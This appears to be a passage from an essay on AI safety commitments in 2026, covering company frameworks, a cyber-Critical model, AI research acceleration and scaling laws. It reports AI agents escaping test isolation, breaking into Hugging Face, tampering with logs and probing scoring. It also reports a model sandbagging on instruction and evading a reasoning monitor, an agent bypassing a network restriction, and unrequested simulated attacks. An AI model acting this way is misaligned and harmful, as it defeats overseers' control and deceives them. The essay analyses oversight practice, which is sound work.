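The second step is the hardest. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give novices some equipment and access to the model, then count how many succeeded in making the weapon. Researchers can substitute something harmless for the dangerous material, but this is slow and expensive, so most tests are of something much easier than the tripwire, such as answering questions about the relevant science. A model that does badly on these tests probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that does well may still lack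 it too. Developers can allow for this uncertainty by making the safeguard compulsory once tests suggest that the ability is close.

In a typical case, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran four tests related to whether the model could help novices make known biological weapons. Astra scored above the warning level on three, but two of those may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI treats the model as having the ability anyway, as a precaution.

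Test scores also depend on the model trying. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate failures, but it caught nearly all of those by the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which was given the same instruction. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would hide an ability without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did.

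### The case for rough rules, and the objection

Karnofsky's main argument is that people who disagree about timing can still agree on an if-then commitment. Those who expect the dangerous ability soon will expect safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away will expect to pay for little more than some tests. The commitment improves on the argument for waiting because it lets people wait but makes them write down beforehand what they are waiting for and what they will do when it comes. Such a commitment also helps companies plan. Anthropic has said its security and safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for the next level of its own policy.

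In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends publishing the early commitments even though they were vague and thinly justified. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risk of damage to a reactor core and drug regulators can demand trials, but nobody can do the same for an AI system that doesn't exist yet, and by the time it exists the risk may already be large. Mature methods could take decades to develop. Karnofsky thinks it is unrealistic to halt AI development for that long and unwise to let it run without restrictions, so he proposes that companies treat safety rules like products, releasing an early version and improving it as they find problems. He suggests that critics should worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their rules and whether they settle the questions they leave open.

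A company that can revise its rule can also remove it when following it becomes expensive. Frequent revision is a bad sign if the company has only come under pressure rather than learned something, and outsiders often can't tell which. This is another case of the goalpost problem, and here the people changing the standard have billions of dollars at stake.

OpenAI's rules show both kinds of change. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI could continue to develop a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower, and could release it only if that risk was "medium" or lower. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the "medium" level. For a model at the top level, Critical, the table of thresholds requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, that halt ends once OpenAI has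 described adequate safeguards, even if it has not implemented them. A separate passage requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether they do, overseen by a committee of its board.

One of the 2025 changes made the rules stricter by lowering the threshold for Critical hacking ability. The 2023 definition included exploiting flaws "across all software projects", which models might never be able to do. The 2025 definition requires this only for many well-protected critical systems.

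OpenAI also removed persuasion from its list of tracked dangers, saying it did not fit the new criteria for severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning completely unconvincing. He accepted that persuasion often calls for a response from all of society, but he did not think this excused OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, criticized OpenAI for not having worked out its response to Critical abilities and said the document was not much of a commitment.

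### Astra at the Critical level

That response became necessary sixteen months later. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks.

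OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed Astra's Critical designation on 1 September. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. It was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, about seven months after the first it treated as High.

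OpenAI released Astra two days later. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version helps with defensive work such as reviewing code for security and refuses to create attacks, though trusted users will eventually get more access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards can also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

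Whether OpenAI kept its rule depends on how strictly one reads it. The company said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. It had not finished the update when it began to suspect that Astra had reached that level; Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the rewriting as still in progress on 18 August. OpenAI also did not halt all development, only the work that fell short of its new controls.

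In OpenAI's favour, it had only a suspicion until the end of August. On 1 September it announced the safeguards that it thought Critical abilities required, against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, and judged that Astra had them. OpenAI had therefore arguably met the condition for lifting the halt by the time the halt applied. A stricter reader could object that the company wrote this standard while preparing to sell Astra, which had to meet it.

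The threshold led OpenAI to accept about four weeks of delays, tighten security, and limit what the public could do with the model. The company would have done much less if it had been waiting for AGI, but most people in 2023 would have expected more from a rule that stopped further development of anything still Critical after safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Other layers of protection should catch some of the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse, and the framework leaves the company to judge how many they need to catch.

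### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, made a firmer commitment to pause development and release whenever the company's safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

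Anthropic's stated reason was that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. Its competitors would carry on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a serious argument, and the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework includes a milder form of it. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to weaken its own. But OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that doing so will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

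One criticism is that Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. A defender can reply that the pledge made more sense when other companies or governments seemed likely to adopt similar rules, and that most of them had not. Even so, a commitment that lapses whenever competitors are close will probably lapse in the very situation people worry about. Chris Painter of METR, the testing organisation, made a different criticism in TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). He warned that without a fixed tripwire, danger might build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

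Karnofsky's framework allows for this kind of revision, and it would be unfair to call every change a betrayal. But this change removed the required response from the if-then commitment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was slowing Astra, while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models needed no pause as long as people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles.

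### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses

The most serious incident of the year involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of roughly 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents contacted each other, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. METR's independent investigation in August found that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

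The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. This suggests that a real incident won't necessarily be an unmistakable sign.

Several pauses followed over the next ten weeks.

| When | What stopped | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the July attack; announced 18 August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
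| From 7 August | OpenAI's internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Until each piece of work met them; much of it was still paused on 18 August |
| On hold by 18 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic's outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
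| By 25 September | Training, testing and use of OpenAI's most capable models with tools | No end date |
| Reported 28 September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October | Shelved |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the August slowdown, the attack and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI gave a smaller cause for the next pause. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents' probing of US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised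 limits in internal tests.

These pauses don't fit the written rules well. The July attack came from a model that OpenAI had not designated Critical, so a company that watched only for the Critical level would have had no warning. The problem with GPT-6.1 was its behavior, which ability thresholds don't measure. Anthropic paused some of its training six months after dropping its general pledge to pause. In 2026, a company could pause without a written commitment to stop, and having one didn't guarantee a complete pause. New evidence of a particular failure seems to have mattered more.

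### Danger without generality

Astra's ratings show that an AI can be very dangerous in some fields without being comparably capable in others. OpenAI rates it Critical for hacking and High for biological and chemical weapons, but below High for improving AI itself. In that area, High means being as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. If OpenAI had combined the three areas into one score, Astra might have looked unremarkable. The 2023 framework triggered safeguards when any single danger rose, because abilities in different fields need not improve together.

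A Critical rating for hacking is therefore only modest evidence that AGI is near. Finding software flaws takes programming skill and persistence over long tasks, which also help with other work, but computer tasks are where these models get the most practice and the quickest feedback. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could become superhuman in a few fields, such as hacking and mathematics, long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. Someone who holds premise 1 can accept everything OpenAI reported about Astra's hacking and still think AGI is far off.

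They can't infer that there is nothing to worry about yet. A dangerous ability justifies concern about that ability, and the remedies will differ for each one. It supports a wider concern only if it is also evidence about whether people can control the systems they build. A sceptic would therefore be partly right to reply that hacking is a familiar danger with familiar remedies, such as fixing flaws quickly and restricting access, and that it is weak evidence about superintelligence.

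The July attack was dangerous because of what the agents tended to do and what they could reach, as well as their ability. OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, which suggests that the weak point was the testing environment. OpenAI later gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests. Astra, the better hacker, never tried, which suggests that a stronger model could be safer than a weaker one.

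The figures come from the company selling the model, and OpenAI later added a warning that a model with no failures in such tests may still be unreliable elsewhere. A result from the UK's AI Security Institute points the other way. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of Astra, with OpenAI's filters for hacking switched off, completed an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, against 6.3% for Sol. The two tests measure different things, because completing an attack takes skill as well as inclination, and a model that is better at hacking will finish more of the attacks it starts. Still, the two results together make it hard to believe that anyone can yet predict how these models will behave in a new setting.

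The attack is slightly better evidence of generality than a test score, because hundreds of agents cooperated on a goal that nobody had given them. That takes more flexibility than running a known attack. But they acted only within computer systems, so the attack is weak evidence that the same agents could run an office.

### Do incidents inform people or accustom them?

The argument for waiting would be stronger if a serious but limited incident always made people more careful, because the first accident would then serve as a warning. But people might mostly get used to incidents, in which case each one would make the next easier to ignore.

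There is decent evidence that the companies learned from the July attack. OpenAI had previously monitored only the training and internal uses it considered riskiest. Afterwards it began to monitor all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. This took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI also built the simulated test described above. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes that summer's events as forcing AI companies to rethink some of their safety assumptions. Two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Anthropic revealed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that one company's accident led another to look harder.

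OpenAI's reactions also grew stronger. Consulting a chatbot without permission is far less serious than breaking into a company, yet the September pause was broader than the July one and had no fixed end. People who were getting used to incidents would probably react less strongly over time.

However, incidents kept happening, and most of them did not disrupt the main product schedule. OpenAI released Astra less than eight weeks after the attack ended. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that this has been going on for years. It asks readers to imagine the conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears to deceive people or pretends to share their aims. It argues that models have since met those conditions or come close, so companies should pause now. Its author chose the conditions with hindsight, which weakens the argument. But the exercise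 is worth trying with one's own list, since a description of July 2026 would probably have alarmed most people who followed AI in 2020.

Research on other technologies supports both answers too. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had seen damage to the seals on shuttle booster rockets after several flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA gradually came to treat this damage as an acceptable risk because each flight had returned safely. In experiments published in 2008, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who learned of a near miss often made riskier choices afterwards, as if a lucky escape were proof of safety. But in later work with Cronin, they found that people became more careful when a near miss was described as a disaster that had almost happened, and less careful when it was described as a disaster avoided.

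OpenAI's statement that its ordinary safeguards would have stopped the agents makes the Hugging Face attack sound like a disaster avoided, while METR's finding that more than half of the agents joined in makes it sound like a disaster that almost happened. Nobody seems to have measured which description the public believes.

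## AI that speeds up AI research as the threshold

Unlike skill at hacking, skill at AI research can help a system make its successors better at everything else. It could also shorten the time left before a dangerous system arrives. For these reasons, AI that speeds up AI research had become by 2026 the leading candidate for the breakthrough that would justify concern.

### Good's argument

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument has four steps:

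1. People will one day build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

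Step 3 follows from the definition, but step 4 does not. Even if a machine designs better than any person, each improvement could be harder than the one before. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points of ability on some scale, and each later one adds half as much as the last. The total gain then always stays below 20 points. If each redesign instead adds as much as the last, the gain has no limit. Good's definition doesn't determine which case is real, although he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

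Good's machine would also be useless as a warning sign, because it would already be superintelligent. But his argument depends only on its skill at designing machines. A system that matched people at AI research but was hopeless at law or poetry could start the same process. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) places the critical milestone at the point where AI can do the work of today's AI researchers. Even that milestone may be set too late, because AI working with people could speed up its own development long before it could do the research alone.

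There are also practical reasons to watch this ability. Much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments on computers, which is the kind of work AI models get the most practice at. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress in months once AI agents automate the research, and that AI developers have identified this as a key ability to monitor. It would also speed up the arrival of a dangerous system, whereas most warning signs are only evidence that one is near. If such a system were ten years away at the old pace, permanently doubling the pace would cut that to five.

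### Four grades of automation

People use "recursive self-improvement" for everything from a chatbot that helps an engineer to a machine that designs its successor with nobody involved. These are very different events, and it helps to separate four grades:

- **Assistance.** A researcher decides what to do, gives the AI pieces of the work and checks the results.
- **Supervised projects.** The AI carries out a whole project, such as building and testing a change to the training method, while a person sets the goal and reviews the outcome.
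- **Choice of research.** The AI decides which questions are worth investigating and which results to build on.
- **Full autonomy.** The AI builds its successor without human help.

The hardest step for AI may be moving from supervised projects to choosing the research. Fifteen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought instead that AI could easily produce many ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. One doctoral student said this difficulty might last because most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, whereas models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

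In late 2026 the leading companies were between assistance and supervised projects. OpenAI describes its research system as an "automated research intern" that works under human direction. In its R&D Automation Index, Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. "Leading" still means working under human supervision, so the index mostly tracks supervised projects. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and no one outside the company has replicated them.

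If Claude's 26% share of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74% of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. At a 90% share, it would be ten times as fast. Real research is messier, since AI also helps with the work it doesn't lead, and people are tempted to run more experiments when each takes less effort. But the calculation shows why automation might have a modest effect for a long time and then a very large one once nearly all the work is automated.

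Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data. Todd projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The projection could easily be wrong, because it rests on a short run of data and the first quarter of the work was probably the easiest to hand over.

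### What the companies have promised to watch for

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written thresholds for this ability into their safety rules.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one threshold at "the ability to cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with better methods. An acceleration counted as dramatic if one year brought as much growth as two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic put the average at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold, in one year. The company has since rewritten the policy but kept a "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

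OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels. A model reaches High, which Astra did not, if it gives every researcher the equivalent of a "mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they had in 2024. A model reaches Critical if it amounts to "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

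The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two such thresholds. One applies when the use of AI has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates. The other applies when a model can fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI" at a similar cost.

These rules would classify the same facts differently. For example, a company's models might be improving at about twice their old pace, mostly because of AI assistance, which is roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic in November 2026.

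| Threshold | What it measures | Met at twice the old pace? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Speed of progress | Borderline |
| OpenAI, High | Help given to each researcher | Arguably |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman agent, or five times the speed | No |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed of progress | Probably, though "substantially" has no number |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability to replace a whole team | No |

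A company can test for an ability before it has much effect, but can confirm a change in speed only after it has happened. Even then, the company may need several months of data to distinguish a new trend from one good model. OpenAI's framework accordingly calls the superhuman agent a leading indicator and the fivefold speed a lagging one. However, a company that watches only for full automation could miss a large acceleration from AI assistance alone.

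### What researchers thought of red lines

Field and colleagues asked researchers about thresholds of this kind. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits.

Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that automation would amplify all the other risks. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth for technical reasons, such as limited computing power. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take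 new ideas to overcome.

The interviewees disagreed about red lines, which Field and colleagues defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. One interviewee, a forecaster, thought red lines were inherently difficult to set because a vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure, while a precise one, such as a score on a particular test, corresponds less closely to the danger it is meant to represent. A company researcher expected verification to be "a nightmare". Another thought that companies might reach any threshold set now and find it was "not that big of a deal", having given up useful progress for nothing. A former company researcher gave the best defence, calling a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", since a crude rule leaves the people it binds less room to argue their way around it.

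Almost all of them favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Five clearly preferred this to fixed thresholds, often without being asked.

The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues recruited some participants because they had published on self-improvement and others through recommendations, so the 20 out of 25 probably overstates concern among AI researchers in general. Only one author devised the categories for the answers. Some interviewees pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies gain from exaggerating their progress, while academics risk looking like cranks if they take an intelligence explosion seriously. The division between the two groups is therefore weak evidence of which is right. The interviews also took place just before Anthropic's progress seems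 to have sped up.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best outside evidence of such a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a small news site, puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

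Mowshowitz reproduces METR's list of what it could see, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews with important staff. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR worked from these records and did not try the unreleased models itself.

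METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of earlier progress in one year. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with a recent model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it added data from newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October.

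The interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of which models to include or how to spread the tests' difficulty along the scale. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

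Overall, most of the METR team concluded that, for well-specified tasks, Anthropic's rate of improvement was roughly double its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They based this judgement partly on evidence that isn't public. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and results that someone can grade, and METR was less sure how far the gains extended to messier work.

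METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and Brinsa reports that one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Staff told METR that AI helped mostly by assisting them. They also described early signs that AI would soon contribute fully autonomously, though it could not yet do so in the most important parts of model training.

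In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these estimates very little weight, partly because people had put little effort into them. In a survey of AI use published in May, METR (2026) had already explained that respondents struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%.

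Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up individuals would not show how much it speeds up the company's research. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for a training run to finish, and may then find that the idea was bad. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from a better measurement, which was that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he calculated that each researcher's output had more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption is a big one, since AI can easily produce more code than a task needs.

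METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would stop further progress within the next 12 months. But its view of these limits had changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in the conclusion.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

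His argument is reasonable for the details of training methods but weaker for the overall conclusion, because the public now has to trust METR on a question where the published evidence is compatible with either almost no acceleration (1.1) or nearly a tripling (2.9). METR has a good record and acknowledged that it needs more trust here than is ideal. According to Bot Mutiny, it also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

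### Has Anthropic passed its threshold?

Whether a pace of 1.9 falls short of the threshold depends on what has to double, and the 2025 policy allowed two readings. Its headline was about acceleration that a model can cause, while its test counted all growth, whatever the cause. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 seems to have used the causal reading. According to the passage Brinsa quotes, AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

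If only AI's contribution counts, we have to separate it from other causes of the faster pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase from 1 to 1.9, its share is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.2 for METR's low figure of 1.3, and 2.6 for its high figure of 3.

Another reasonable way to calculate AI's effect is to compare Anthropic's pace with what it would be without AI. The 20% of the extra 0.9 that doesn't come from AI is 0.18, so the pace without AI would be 1.18. AI multiplies that pace by 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6.

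| | Low | Index result | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total pace compared with before | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Old pace plus AI's contribution | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Actual pace divided by pace without AI | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

So by every method, the range includes values above and below two. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace for AI's contribution alone to double the old pace, or about 2.7 times for AI to double what the company could do without it. The 80% is itself a guess. METR's baseline also differs from the one in the 2025 policy. The policy compared growth in effective compute with 2018 to 2024, while METR compared index scores with 2024 and 2025, and no simple formula converts one measure into the other.

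The private version of Anthropic's August report, which METR read, was less certain than the public one. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

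METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, saying that on her reading of METR's study and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration had already been crossed.

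This was the second time in a year that METR had questioned Anthropic's reasoning on the subject. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and METR thought the argument did not account for the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. Anthropic has since admitted that it missed an earlier acceleration.

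Anthropic was also more cautious with investors than in its August report, stating in its filing for a sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Companies have legal reasons to disclose every serious risk in such filings, so the phrase may partly reflect lawyers' caution. They also have a reason not to admit that they have already passed a threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the weeks after METR's study, including where it stands against its policy.

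### The sceptics' replies

The simplest alternative to a lasting acceleration is that one model was unusually good. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic first showed in the spring of 2026, scored well above the company's earlier trend. Todd suggested several ordinary explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before METR's study. The result might be a fluke, or Anthropic, which had been behind on the index, might have caught up. Anthropic might also have increased its training compute by an unusual amount. That would bring forward progress that was coming anyway, but the increases could not continue at that rate. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a much larger model.

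METR had data that Todd lacked. The newer unreleased models kept improving after Mythos, which makes a single jump less likely. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not responsible, which counts against Todd's last explanation, but outsiders can't verify that. METR also accepted that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent doubling is a return to normal.

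A user of the forum LessWrong redrew METR's graph to test a mixture of the two explanations. In dprkay's Shortform (2026), a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data quite well. The fit was informal, and an AI model drew the graphs, but the correction is useful because a jump and a change of slope have different consequences. If growth sped up by that much and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would bring the pace to about 1.5 times the earlier rate, clearly below Anthropic's threshold. That would still be an acceleration, and the AI that caused it would still be improving.

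The larger problem for anyone waiting for this sign is that the evidence is held inside companies, and none of these replies helps much with that. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a single step up at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models the public has never used. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep their research-capable models internal, and only a fifth expected public release. Tests of public models are also becoming less informative, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, two weeks after METR's study of Anthropic.

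The delay also matters more if research really has sped up. If Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold by 15 July, the public learned of the possibility 113 days later. At 1.9 times the old pace, the company would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about seven months.

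## What scaling is and how much of the progress it explains

METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. Yet many people in the field think compute is nearly all that AI still needs to reach general intelligence. If they are right, AI will probably get there without another breakthrough in method.

Scaling means adding compute, data or model size to a known method. Developers can do this at three stages:

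- **Pre-training.** They train a larger network to predict more text.
- **Reinforcement learning.** They have the model attempt more problems.
- **Answering.** They let the finished model write longer working, or make many attempts and choose among them.

A developer pays for pre-training and reinforcement learning once per model, but pays for extra computation on answers every time someone asks a question. An ability can therefore be expensive to use when it first appears and become cheap later, as happened with the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark.

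### The power law

The best-known evidence for scaling comes from pre-training. Before each fragment of text, or token, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If p were always 50%, the loss would be 0.69, and if p were always 25%, it would be 1.39.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The shape of the network made little difference. Loss depended mostly on model size, data and compute, and it followed a power law in each one as long as the other two were not holding it back. With compute divided in the best way between size and data, the law was

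L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, which is 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. The next 11% costs ten times as much again. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million times the compute.

Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, developers should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice and trained several models with 175 to 530 billion weights on only about 300 billion tokens each.

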